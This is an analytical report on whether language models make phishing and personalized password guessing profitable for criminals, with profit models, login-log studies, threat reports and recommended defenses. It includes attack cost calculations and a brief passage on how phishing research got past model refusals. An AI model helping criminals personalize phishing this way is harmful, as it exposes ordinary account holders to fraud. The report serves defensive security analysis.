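Heiding and colleagues report in their abstract that AI makes phishing "up to 50×" more profitable in large campaigns. They are comparing fully automated emails with those of human experts, apparently by profit per hour of the attacker's time. At the global average wage and the highest conversion rate, they estimate that automated emails earn $341.90 an hour and expert emails $9.40, a factor of 36. At the middle rate the figures are $98.00 and $1.20, a factor of about 80. At the lowest rate the experts lose money, so there is no meaningful ratio. *Human study on AI spear phishing campaigns*, an online summary of the research, also gives 50 as the factor by which AI reduces costs.

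Profit per target differs much less than profit per hour. The software's profit per person is 1.2 times the experts' at the highest conversion rate and 2.7 times at the middle one. The hourly gap is large because the software reaches 60 people an hour and an expert reaches two. The software would therefore add little for an attacker with a short list of targets but a great deal for one with an unlimited list.

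Even the hourly comparison is biased toward the software, because the model assumes the experts spend 30 minutes on every recipient. In the experiment, they wrote one email for their whole group. Dividing that half hour among the 24 people who received the email gives 75 seconds each, which raises the experts' profit at the middle conversion rate from $1.20 to about $80 an hour, not far below the software's $98. With a more varied audience, the experts would have to write more emails, and the gap in hourly profit would widen again.

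The model also counts 15 minutes of labor for each generic email, although everyone in the group received the same text. As a result, generic phishing usually earns less than a job in its results. Heiding and colleagues cite an earlier simulation by Konradt and others that also found phishing generally unprofitable. But a sender who sends one message to 100,000 people spends almost no time on each.

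The break-even sizes above don't apply to an attacker who already sends generic emails, because that attacker gains only the extra income from personalizing, minus the extra cost. In Braunschweig, 5.3 percent of the generic emails sent to people with public information drew a click, compared with 10.0 percent of the software's emails. At $136 per success, the extra clicks are worth about 50 cents per target at the highest conversion rate, 15 cents at the middle one and 4 cents at the lowest. Personalizing costs nearly 8 cents more per email, counting the minute of labor. To recover the cost of the software, the attacker would need about 38,000 targets at the highest conversion rate and about 225,000 at the middle one. At the lowest rate, the attacker would earn more from generic emails.

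The gap between generic and personalized emails was much larger among the volunteers, and a gap that size would bring in far more extra income, so the estimate also depends on the setting. The estimate extends Herley's argument about scale too. Software has reduced the cost of personalizing from dollars to cents, but generic phishing costs about a cent, so an attacker who can find more addresses might earn more by sending more generic emails than by personalizing each one.

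### Guessing passwords with a limited number of tries

Studies of password guessing don't estimate profits, but the same calculation applies. Unlike a phisher, who can send twice as many emails by spending twice as much, a guesser who has used up the permitted attempts on an account can't buy more, however cheap computing becomes.

Preparing personalized guesses already cost almost nothing before language models, so they can save attackers little on computing. KNNGuess needs about a second per person to prepare 1,000 guesses, ten times the monthly limit that NIST advised. Language models can help attackers make better use of their attempts, but their measured success rate within 100 guesses is at most ten percentage points higher than that of earlier programs. The value of each additional guess also falls quickly, since most successes come in the first ten.

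Credential stuffing and password spraying try only one or a few passwords per account before moving to the next, which has its own limit on attempts. Carlini and colleagues count buying leaked credentials among an attack's upfront costs, which don't grow with each additional login. Each additional account costs close to nothing to try, so even a very low success rate can be profitable. Attackers who research each person before guessing pay for that research on every account, including the ones they fail to get into.

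The success rates in Sections 2 and 3 allow a rough estimate of how much an account must be worth for personalization to pay. Zou and colleagues' lowest rate with personal facts, 12.5 percent in 100 tries, is about ten percentage points higher than the rate for a list of popular passwords. If a detailed profile costs $3 and adds ten points to the chance of a correct guess, the accounts it opens must be worth more than $30 each on average. Herley considers most passwords outside banking worthless to a thief, so most accounts would be worth less than that.

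The threshold is probably even higher than $30. Zou and colleagues' data already included the personal facts, whereas an attacker would sometimes find the wrong ones or none. A correct guess may also fail to open the account or yield any money. A two-cent profile would lower the threshold to 20 cents if it were just as useful, but such profiles mostly describe people's work.

### Which targets could repay the research

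Researching a target is most likely to pay when one account is worth thousands of dollars. Carlini and colleagues make the same exception for attackers with specific high-profit targets in mind. In 2025, the FBI received 24,768 complaints about business email compromise, in which criminals use a hijacked or imitated work account to divert payments. Reported losses were $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. Account takeovers cost victims $359.7 million in about 4,700 complaints, or roughly $76,500 per complaint. A $3 profile and half an hour of an expert's time both cost little compared with these losses.

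The averages include only attacks that victims noticed and reported, not the many that failed. They also don't show that attackers got in by guessing passwords. The FBI links its account takeover figures to criminals who posed as banks' support staff, so deception probably caused many of the losses. The figures therefore show how much some accounts are worth, but they justify researching targets for phishing more clearly than for guessing. The attacker also has to know who controls such accounts, and a company's finance director is much easier to identify than a wealthy private person.

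Some attackers want one particular account, whatever it contains. The hack-for-hire services charged $100 to $460 for a Gmail account, a price that depended on the customer's interest in a person and hardly at all on the account's resale value. Heiding and colleagues leave espionage and sabotage out of their model for a similar reason, and mention the 2016 attack on John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, as a case in which full automation might not be the best choice. Stuffing and spraying don't suit these attackers well, because they open whichever accounts happen to be weak. If no old password of the target has leaked, personal facts may be the guesser's best remaining option, but the guesser faces the same limit on attempts as anyone else.

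## What do attackers do in practice?

Most recorded password attacks try a leaked or very common password once or twice per account. In the most detailed study of attacks on login systems, only about 1 percent of the attack traffic came from attackers who made many guesses at the same person's password, and most of those guesses were popular passwords. Criminals have begun to use language models to personalize phishing, but there is almost no evidence that they personalize password guesses. Such guesses would be hard to detect in the records that services keep.

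### Inside two universities' login systems

The best data on attacks against real login systems come from *Araña* (Islam, Bohuk and colleagues, 2023), which analyzed more than 34 million login requests at two large universities. Before ChatGPT was released, a monitoring tool ran for seven months at the first university and three at the second. It recorded where each request came from, whether it succeeded, and some properties of the password, such as whether it appeared in a known leak. The tool encrypted the passwords and destroyed them within a day.

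A single failed login is weak evidence of an attack, because a thief's wrong password looks like the owner's typo. The researchers therefore grouped requests by internet address and day, then discarded the groups that looked harmless. A program sorted the rest into 1,006 clusters of similar behavior. The researchers examined the most suspicious clusters by hand and judged 29 to be attacks.

In 21 of the 29 attacks, the attackers tried between one and two passwords per username on average, and most of these 21 were credential stuffing. In the other eight, they tried an average of 25 or more per username. The table shows some of the attacks on the second university.

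| Attack | Requests | Usernames | Passwords per username | Accounts opened | Requests per opened account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bulk attacks, nearly all on usernames that didn't exist there | 202,877 | about 104,000 | 1.0 | 0 | none opened |
| Credential stuffing over 15 days | 13,289 | 8,192 | 1.0 | 501 | 27 |
| Credential stuffing within a day | 10,535 | 7,771 | 1.0 | 258 | 41 |
| Mostly close variants of leaked passwords, first attack | 6,290 | 2,513 | 1.6 | 35 | 180 |
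| Mostly close variants of leaked passwords, second attack | 5,199 | 1,756 | 1.6 | 83 | 63 |
| Many guesses per person | 3,174 | 127 | 25 | 2 | 1,587 |

The two bulk attacks in the first row made up more than half of the attack traffic the researchers identified at both universities, but they compromised no accounts. Only 286 of their requests named a real user. The attackers apparently had not checked whether the people on the list had accounts there, which makes sense only if an extra request costs almost nothing.

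The attackers seem to have opened 1,157 accounts, 1,116 of them at the second university. Several campaigns often opened the same account, so the counts for individual campaigns add up to more than the total. The logs show that these logins succeeded, but the researchers inferred that they came from attackers based on the login attempts that accompanied them. Security staff at the first university already knew about 37 of its 41 accounts, while staff at the second had flagged only six. When the researchers reported the first 823 accounts to the second university, staff confirmed 373 and thought the other 450 had probably been broken into, but they no longer had the logs to check. They also couldn't confirm or rule out the remaining 293.

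Attackers also succeeded far more often at the second university. Credential stuffing and similar attacks opened 41 accounts at the first university with about 76,000 requests, and more than 1,100 at the second with about 80,000 (excluding the two misdirected bulk attacks). The tool monitored only the main web login at the first university but every login at the second, where most attacks targeted an old email login that supported neither MFA nor rate limiting. Attackers who can find a login like that have little reason to improve their guesses.

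### Several guesses at one person

The attack that most resembles targeted guessing took place on a single day at the second university, when an attacker made about 25 different guesses against each of 127 users. Islam and colleagues call it targeted because it concentrated on a few people, which is also how Herley and Schechter use the word. The term doesn't imply that the attacker knew anything about them. More than 81 percent of the guesses were among the 1,000 most common passwords in known leaks, and the researchers conclude that the attacker was working from a list of popular passwords.

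The result fits that conclusion. Two successes among 127 people is 1.6 percent, and with so few, the underlying rate could be from well under 1 percent to about 5.5 percent. Guessing only popular passwords also opened few accounts in Pal and colleagues' tests, at most 2.5 percent in 100 guesses.

About 30 percent of the guesses in this attack also closely resembled a password that had leaked with the same username. The attacker may have adapted some guesses to the person, or the leaked passwords may already have resembled popular ones. The second explanation is more likely because most of the guesses were common passwords.

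The study could not have recognized a guess built from personal facts. The tool hid the usernames from the researchers, and none of its measurements compared a password with the account holder's name, birthdate or other personal details. A guess of Otto's name on Anna Berg's account would have appeared in the log only as a failed login, with the password's strength and whether it had leaked. A run of guesses that were neither popular nor leaked would have looked unusual, but none of the eight attacks with many guesses per person fits that description. In the least typical of them, someone tried about 39 different passwords on each of three usernames over four days, without success. Only 15 percent of those passwords were in the weakest category, but 59 percent had appeared in known leaks.

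There is clearer evidence that attackers used old passwords. In the two attacks in the table that used close variants, more than nine in ten requests named a user who appeared in a known leak. About a fifth used the leaked password exactly, and about 70 percent used a slightly changed version. Islam and colleagues think the attackers had a leak that the researchers lacked, in which the same people had chosen slightly different passwords. Targeted guessing from an old password would produce a similar pattern, but they argue that a program doing this would normally try many passwords per person, and these attackers tried fewer than two.

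That reason isn't conclusive. Such programs succeed mostly with their first few guesses, so an attacker who submitted only the most likely guess would have left the same trace. Still, the researchers' explanation is probably right, because using someone else's list takes less work than running a guessing program.

Reports of hijacked accounts give mixed evidence on the same point. The researchers looked up the last successful login before each report. At the first university, the password used in that login was a close variant of a leaked one in 19 percent of cases, and only 2 percent of cases matched a leaked username and password exactly. This suggests that slightly altered passwords leave people exposed. At the second university, only 1.5 percent were close variants, while 11 percent were exact matches. The last login before a report may have been the owner's, and the researchers give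 no comparable figures for accounts that were not hijacked.

*Data Breaches, Phishing, or Malware?* (2017), an earlier study of the underground trade in stolen logins by Thomas, Li and colleagues, also found little sign of repeated guessing. According to Islam and colleagues, the study used login data only to report a lack of evidence for attacks that try many guesses on one account. It too looked for repeated guesses, which are at best a rough sign that an attacker knows something about the person.

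### What Microsoft's 97 percent counts

Microsoft sees far more logins than two universities do. Its October 2025 article *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* reports that more than 97 percent of identity attacks (attempts to sign in as somebody else) were password attacks. Help Net Security's *What Microsoft’s 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement* identifies these as password spraying or brute force (trying many passwords on an account). Harris (2025), in *97% Of Identity Attacks Involve Passwords, Says Microsoft*, ties the figure to the first half of 2025, when identity attacks rose by 32 percent.

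The 97 percent is a share of attempts and not of successful break-ins, and the two can be very different. Suppose one attacker sprays three passwords on each of a million accounts and opens one account in 10,000. Another makes ten guesses at each of 1,000 people whose old passwords have leaked, and succeeds with 3.3 percent of them, the rate that Pal and colleagues measured at Cornell. These invented attackers compare as follows:

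| | Attempts | Share of attempts | Accounts opened | Share of accounts opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spraying | 3,000,000 | 99.7% | 100 | 75% |
| Targeted guessing | 10,000 | 0.3% | 33 | 25% |

The second attacker is responsible for a quarter of the break-ins but would barely show up in statistics on attempts. Both attackers would also be in the same category in those statistics, because a guess based on Anna's dog is still a password attack.

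Microsoft (2025) reports in its *Digital Defense Report* that 28 percent of the breaches its investigators examined began with phishing or other deception, 18 percent with unpatched web systems, and 12 percent with remote access services exposed to the internet. These figures cover serious breaches of organizations, not attacks on private email accounts. But they show that a method can account for nearly all attempts without being the way most serious intrusions begin.

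The yearly figures also don't establish a trend. A year earlier, Microsoft put the share of password attacks at more than 99 percent, but ITPro's *Microsoft logs 600 million identity attacks per day* notes that this included phishing. The fall from 99 to 97 percent may be due entirely to a change in definition.

The latest edition of the report, Microsoft (2026), covers July 2025 to June 2026. Microsoft analyzed about 31 million signs of risky logins on an average day, down from 38 million the year before. These are warnings, not attacks, so attackers may have done less, or Microsoft may have changed what triggers a warning. Microsoft's main findings emphasize people. It reports that phishing, impersonation and tricks that get users to run malicious software themselves are still effective, "even as AI changes their speed, scale, and personalization".

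Attackers can also buy stolen passwords instead of guessing them. The 2025 edition describes a market in which some criminals use malicious software to collect saved passwords from infected computers and sell them to others. A bought password probably still works, while finding one by guessing takes research and luck. If stolen passwords are cheap, they limit how much a better guess is worth, just as Herley argued that mass attackers push down the price of everything a targeted attacker might sell.

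### Language models in criminal hands

There is much stronger evidence that criminals use language models for phishing than for guessing passwords. Microsoft lists automated phishing and highly convincing fraudulent messages among the uses that attackers had adopted by mid-2025. This establishes that attackers use language models for phishing, but not how often they do so or whether the messages work better than the ones they replaced.

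The most specific case is EvilTokens, a service that supplies phishing tools to other criminals. It is linked to device code phishing, in which the attacker gets the victim to approve access on the genuine login page and so enters the account without learning the password. In *Organised crime operating like a tech startup*, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in June that the group behind EvilTokens had increased its AI-enabled attacks by 1,380 percent that year, and that AI had allowed "personalization at an unprecedented level".

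An increase of 1,380 percent is almost a fifteenfold rise, but from an unknown starting point. It could be a rise from 100 attacks to 1,480, or from 100,000 to nearly 1.5 million. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape*, which covers January to March 2026, suggests that the starting point was low. It reports early signs of device code phishing, sometimes with the help of EvilTokens, but not yet on the scale of the main trends. Both accounts support the conclusion that criminals are using EvilTokens and that its use grew. The claim that personalization caused the growth is an inference, since criminals might have adopted EvilTokens just as eagerly to avoid building their own tools.

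Such a service may matter more because it spreads its costs among customers than because it writes well. Heiding and colleagues calculated their break-even sizes for a single attacker who pays $16,120 to develop the software. If, hypothetically, 100 customers shared that cost, each would pay about $161. With the click rate from the Braunschweig test, the break-even size would fall from about 16,300 people to 163 at the highest conversion rate, and from 69,500 to 695 at the middle rate. A real service would charge more than its costs, but a small-scale criminal could still make money from a list of a few hundred or a few thousand people.

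Most email fraud still isn't personalized, even in business email compromise, where the large losses ought to make researching victims worthwhile. Microsoft counted about 10.7 million such attacks in the first three months of 2026 and attributes most of them to generic, low-effort messages. Criminals may not have caught up with the technology yet, or they may have a good reason to start with a generic message. The first message only has to get a reply, and the attacker can then spend time on the few people who answer. That would also solve Herley's problem of finding profitable victims, because the victims identify themselves. If attackers do work this way, they personalize later in the conversation, and a count of first messages would miss the personalization.

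Attackers have also used AI in attacks that have little to do with individuals. In a summary of the 2026 report, Microsoft describes a progression that begins with an espionage campaign in autumn 2025, reported by Anthropic, in which AI helped coordinate the attack. It ends with the first documented case of automated ransomware extortion, in July 2026. In intrusions Microsoft has seen that share elements with the July case, the attackers got in through internet-facing services with known weaknesses, not by deceiving anyone or guessing a password. Microsoft also reports that the volume of AI-coordinated attacks remains low and that people still direct most complex intrusions. These cases show that attackers can hand more of the work to software, but they are not evidence of personalized credential attacks.

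Stolen chatbot histories could make research on people cheaper, because attackers would not need to search for information. According to Microsoft, malicious browser extensions posing as AI assistants reached nearly 900,000 installations and collected their users' chat histories, which often contained logins. People tell chatbots things they would never post, so these histories would help attackers write personalized messages and guess passwords. It is a reasonable worry that criminals have used them this way, but only the collection is documented.

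### What the missing evidence means

These sources contain no documented campaign of password guessing based on personal facts. Such attacks may be rare, or they may be too small for anyone to notice.

A small attack would be hard to see in this evidence. Islam and colleagues set out to find large campaigns with few false alarms, and they acknowledge that their filters may have missed others. At the second university, they examined clusters with at least 5,000 requests or usernames, or an average of at least 25 passwords per user. Ten careful password guesses for each of 100 people would have fallen below all of these thresholds.

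The universities' security staff probably had the same blind spot. When the researchers ranked login activity by volume, number of users and consecutive days of activity, the top 50 entries all involved accounts that staff had already reported as hijacked. The researchers suspect that existing detection relies on roughly these three signs. Staff attributed 69 percent of the reported cases at the first university to bulk testing of logins, and gave no specific cause for 99 percent at the second. They would have recorded an account opened by guessing a pet's name only as compromised, if they recorded it at all.

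The reason to think attackers rarely research their targets is that they have easier options. The most productive stuffing attack in the table opened one account per 27 requests without any research. Even the list of 127 people, which took no effort to research, yielded only two accounts. An attacker who could reach the old email login would have looked up personal facts only if they expected them to help a lot. This argument is weaker for attackers who want one particular person's account, and their attacks would also leave the fewest traces.

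How well each explanation fits depends on the scale of the attack. Ten guesses at each of 10,000 users would have produced 100,000 requests, more than all but one of the 29 clusters contained. The researchers' filter might have discarded even those requests if they had arrived in small enough batches. But staff and researchers at the two universities were both searching for attacks, and targeted guessing on a mass scale would have been hard to overlook, so it probably wasn't happening there during those months. The logs provide almost no evidence about whether attackers made a handful of guesses at a few chosen people.

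They also can't show what has changed since language models became good at reading what people post. The login data are several years old, and Microsoft's more recent reports count all password attacks together. A login service could find out more by checking, at each failed login, whether the password contains the account holder's name or birthdate, and storing only the result. The tool at the two universities already handled leaked passwords this way. Such a check would still miss Otto, because the university has no record of Anna's dog.

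## Which defenses change the result?

Passkeys and logins that require more than a password do the most to make personalized attacks unprofitable, because a guessed or stolen password is then worth little. Limiting guesses and checking passwords against leaked ones also help and cost little, but many websites don't limit guesses. Language models recognize phishing emails well in tests, though the tests give little evidence of how often the models mistake ordinary mail for phishing. Training people and removing personal information from the web seem to help less.

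### How much a defense has to stop

Most defenses lower the attacker's chance of success, and the profit formula from Heiding and colleagues gives an estimate of how far they have to lower it. At the Braunschweig click rate of 10 percent and $136 per success, a personalized email costs just under nine cents and loses money if fewer than about 0.64 percent of clicks lead to a success. If 7.9 percent of clicks would otherwise succeed, the defenses together have to stop about 92 percent of successes to make the attack unprofitable. If the rate would otherwise be 2.35 percent, they have to stop about 73 percent. Weaker defenses still help by raising the break-even size.

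These thresholds apply to attackers who want small sums from many people. Victims of business email compromise reported losing $123,000 on average, and at that amount the same email would cover its cost even if defenses stopped 99.9 percent of attacks.

### Making guesses fail

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set the current American rules on logins for government systems, and other services may follow them. The chapter on passwords and their alternatives, *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, requires a service to stop accepting a password after at most 100 failed attempts. A successful login should reset the count so that the owner's typing mistakes don't add up.

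A stricter limit on guesses does not reduce successes proportionally, because attackers try their best guesses first. With a limit of 10 guesses, Pal and colleagues' program would still have had more than half of its successes at Cornell.

Many websites seem not to limit password guesses. Al Roomi and Li, in *A Large-Scale Measurement of Website Login Policies* (2023), used software to open test accounts, enter a series of wrong passwords and then enter the right one. Of about 18,000 sites where the test worked, 24 percent limited guesses, compared with 33.6 percent among the 10,000 most popular sites.

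The true shares may be higher. Problems with CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep out automated visitors, made the software fail on 52 percent of the sites where it had opened an account for this test. The researchers then tested ten of the failed sites by hand and found limits on three, which fits the main result, but the sample is tiny. A site that allows more wrong passwords than the researchers tried would also count as having no limit. Still, they cite an earlier test of 182 sites among the 500 most popular, in which only 51 limited guesses, so even popular sites often lack limits.

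Leaked passwords are easier to deal with. NIST requires services to compare each new password with a list of common and compromised ones and reject any match. This check removes the cheapest attack, credential stuffing. Similar precautions had nearly ended exact reuse at Cornell. But people may respond to a rejection by changing one character, so NIST also tells services to help them choose a better password. A check at sign-up misses passwords that leak later, so services need to repeat it or act on news of a leak.

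Experts disagree about whether services should also ban passwords that contain the owner's own details. NIST's rules have services compare the whole password with the list, not the words inside it. MIT CSAIL's password policy, *pass-requirements*, also forbids passwords that contain the username. Ding Wang, the first author of the TarGuess paper, argued in a comment on NIST's draft that a site should reject a password only because it is easy to guess, whatever words it contains. His argument is sound, since a long, unusual phrase can contain a name and still be hard to guess. But a ban might also stop many weak passwords. The Chinese railway site, for example, knew the account names and birthdates that many of its customers' passwords contained, so it could have checked for them.

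A service can't tell whether a password contains personal details unless it has information about the user. *Password Strength Analysis Through Social Network Data Exposure* presents a tool that starts from a person's name and photograph, finds their Facebook, LinkedIn and Instagram pages, and rates a password against what those pages reveal. The researchers tested it with 100 volunteers and measured how well it rated passwords, but not whether anyone then chose a safer one. A service that used such a tool would also have to profile its customers, which many of them would dislike.

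A password manager can generate a random password for each site. These passwords have no connection with Otto, Anna's birthday or her old passwords, so nothing an attacker learns about her helps to guess them. NIST requires services to allow password managers and recommends letting people paste passwords. Al Roomi and Li found that only about 1 percent of sites block pasting. NIST also forbids services from asking security questions such as the name of a first pet, which may appear in someone's public pictures.

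None of this protects a password that its owner types into a fake page. NIST's *Strength of Passwords*, an appendix to the same guidelines, notes that phishing works as well on long, complex passwords as on simple ones.

### When the attacker has the right password

A service can refuse a login even when the password is correct. Risk-based authentication compares each login with the person's earlier ones, using details such as the network and the browser, and asks for further proof if the login looks unusual. Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues (2022), in *Pump Up Password Security!*, tested a method that multiplies one ratio for each detail:

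risk score = (share of all logins with this detail ÷ share of this person's logins with it) × … × (chance that attackers choose this person ÷ this person's share of all logins)

Suppose 2 percent of all logins come from a certain network. If 80 percent of Anna's logins come from it, the first share divided by the second is 0.025. If only 0.1 percent of hers do, the ratio is 20, and the score for a login from that network is 800 times higher. The service sets the score above which it asks for more proof or blocks the login.

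Wiefling and colleagues tested a method that checks login details beyond the password, using 31.3 million logins by 3.3 million customers of a Norwegian telecommunications company, collected over more than a year. It stopped over 99 percent of simulated attackers who had the right password and matched the victim in some of those details, and it rarely bothered real customers. Real attackers might do better or worse. The researchers also reported that very few services used such checks in 2022, although they are an inexpensive way to protect people who never turn on extra security.

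If the check stopped 99 percent of correct guesses, an attacker using $3 profiles would profit only if the accounts they broke into were worth more than $3,000 each, instead of $30.

Almost any kind of MFA is enough to defend against password guessing. One-time codes may not stop phishing, though, because a victim who types a password into a fake page may type in the code as well. NIST does not consider these codes phishing-resistant because nothing ties a typed code to the genuine site. WebAuthn, the standard behind passkeys, qualifies because it ties the login to the site's verified address.

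Microsoft states that phishing-resistant MFA can stop over 99 percent of identity attacks even if the attacker has the right password. It doesn't explain how it calculated the figure. Most of the attacks it counts are bulk password guessing, which should fail at any login that needs more than a password. The figure is therefore good evidence that MFA defeats mass attacks, but it doesn't measure an account's chance of surviving an attacker who targets it specifically and is prepared to spend time on its owner.

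MFA protects only the people who use it, and the available adoption figures are old. Wiefling and colleagues cite rates of 2.5 percent on Twitter and about 4 percent on Facebook in 2021. Google planned to switch MFA on for 150 million users by the end of that year, less than a tenth of its total. Adoption has probably risen since, but Microsoft gives no current rate.

The MFA adoption rate matters because an attacker who can't tell which accounts have MFA wastes research on them. The $30 threshold would rise to only about $31 if 4 percent of accounts had MFA, but to $60 if half did. Low adoption protects the people who have MFA but leaves attacks on everyone else almost as profitable as before.

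Attackers have also recently used passkeys as bait. The Hacker News' *Attackers Use Passkey Phishing to Hijack Microsoft Cloud Accounts and Exfiltrate Data* (2026) describes a campaign that Microsoft had been detecting since May. Callers posing as the IT help desk told employees to update their passkey or other login settings immediately and directed them to fake sign-in pages. After getting in, the attackers added their own login methods and collected files and email.

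This suggests that an account is only as safe as the weakest login it accepts, not that anyone broke a passkey, since passkeys don't work on counterfeit pages. Passkeys also can't prevent device code phishing, which uses the genuine page. Organizations have to separately control who may approve new devices and add new login methods.

Passkeys can't stop personalized attacks that need no login, such as emails that persuade an employee to make a payment. The same article reports that criminals sent over a million emails between August 3 and 5, 2026, posing as the chief executives of the companies they targeted and asking accounts departments to pay a false invoice. There were signs that the criminals had used generative AI to tailor the emails.

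### Filtering the message

Heiding and colleagues tested whether language models can recognize phishing, using 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones. Each model rated how suspicious an email was, and a rating of at least 50 out of 100 counted as an alarm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97.25 percent of the phishing emails and raised no false alarms, while GPT-4o did much worse.

| Emails | Number | Flagged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Flagged by GPT-4o |
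|---|---|---|---|
| Written by software for the volunteers | 51 | 100% | 15% |
| Written by five models for invented people | 250 | 100% | 2% to 50%, depending on the model that wrote them |
| Written by human experts | 9 | 100% | 55% |
| Ordinary phishing from public collections | 53 | 81% | 69% |
| Legitimate | 18 | 0% | 11% |

Claude missed only about ten emails, all of them ordinary phishing. It caught all 301 emails that models wrote, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they all came from the same instructions. Claude often cited the sender as a reason for suspicion, so it might do worse with emails from a hijacked account of someone the recipient knows.

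In Braunschweig, the university's commercial filter flagged one of 3,949 emails when Czybik and colleagues tested it against their attack. The two results are compatible because the tests were very different. In the other test, researchers asked a language model how suspicious each email was, and 95 percent of the emails were phishing. A commercial filter has to sort all of an organization's mail, most of it genuine, and a single well-written seminar invitation contains little evidence of phishing. Czybik and colleagues note that filtering gets easier once a campaign shows a pattern, and that their senders' names would have formed such a pattern.

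False alarms are probably the larger difference. Claude was tested on only 18 legitimate emails, so its true false alarm rate could be anywhere from zero to about one in six. If the rate were 1 percent and one email in 1,000 were phishing, then among 100,000 emails Claude would catch 97 of the 100 phishing emails and flag 999 genuine ones. That many false alarms would soon annoy users, so filter makers have good reason to be cautious about flagging emails. Neither study tested its detector on the other's emails, so it's unclear how much the detector matters and how much the emails do.

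Screening 1,000 emails with a language model cost $3 to $9. That is less per email than the attacker spends, but the organization has to screen all its mail, not just the phishing emails. Heiding and colleagues estimate that most models would already prevent more losses than they cost. With the Braunschweig click rate and the highest conversion rate, a personalized phishing email costs its recipients about $1.07 on average, so screening pays for itself if at least one email in 120 to 360 is such an attack, depending on the screening cost. At the middle conversion rate, at least one in 36 to 107 would have to be an attack. Screening only mail from unknown senders or using cheaper models would reduce the cost.

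### Training people and hiding the facts

Training has a mixed record. Czybik and colleagues cite studies in which it worked and others that found little effect, including a 2025 controlled study of training in practice by Ho and others. At Czybik and colleagues' own university, 5.3 percent of academic staff and 7.0 percent of other staff clicked in two simulated campaigns in 2024. In the later experiment, 4.1 percent clicked on a similar generic email. The staff may have learned to spot such emails, although absences and unused accounts could also explain the drop. 10.4 percent still clicked on the software's personalized emails, at most a few weeks after the university had warned them.

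BIFOLD sensibly recommends including personalized attacks in training, but these results give no evidence that training could stop 73 percent of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, let alone 92 percent. Training may be most useful for getting people to report suspicious emails quickly.

To defend against profiling, Heiding and colleagues propose that people keep online the professional information that helps them find work and delete whatever helps only an attacker. They haven't tested whether this reduces clicks. In Braunschweig, the people with the longest profiles clicked least, so trimming a long profile might not reduce clicks. Czybik and colleagues still recommend limiting unnecessary details, especially those that link to an email address, but accept that universities and public bodies have to publish names and roles.

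Deleting personal information is also a slow way to protect a password. Anna would have to find every picture of Otto, including those her friends have posted, and she can't remove her old password from the shopping site's leak. She could change her passwords in an afternoon, which would make both the pictures and the leaked password useless to a guesser.

### What model providers can refuse

Most models refused when Heiding and colleagues openly asked for phishing emails, but these safeguards didn't prevent the experiment. The researchers explain that a good phishing email can differ from a genuine one only in the sender's intention. Stricter refusals would therefore also block legitimate work. A provider may find it easier to notice one customer who researches thousands of strangers and writes to each of them than to judge whether a single email is phishing.

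Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what provider safeguards can achieve. Czybik and colleagues personalized their emails with such models, so no provider could refuse a request, watch for unusual activity or close the account. Safeguards on commercial models may still deny criminals the strongest tools, but they can't restore the labor cost that used to protect most people from personalized attacks.

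### What to do first

Someone like Anna should start with her email account, because other services send their password reset links there. She should add a passkey, or another form of MFA if the provider doesn't offer passkeys, and then do the same for her bank. Next, she should use a password manager to replace every password she has used on more than one site. If someone calls or writes to say her login needs updating, she should open the site herself instead of following a link.

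An organization should first require passkeys or similar logins for email, remote access, administrators and anyone who can make payments. It also has to disable old logins that accept a password alone, like the email login that drew most of the attacks at one university in Islam and colleagues' study. Adding a new login method should require proof as strong as the login itself, and staff should confirm unexpected payment requests by calling a number they already have. BIFOLD advises organizations to assume that some accounts will be compromised anyway. Limiting what each account can reach reduces what an attacker gains from those accounts.
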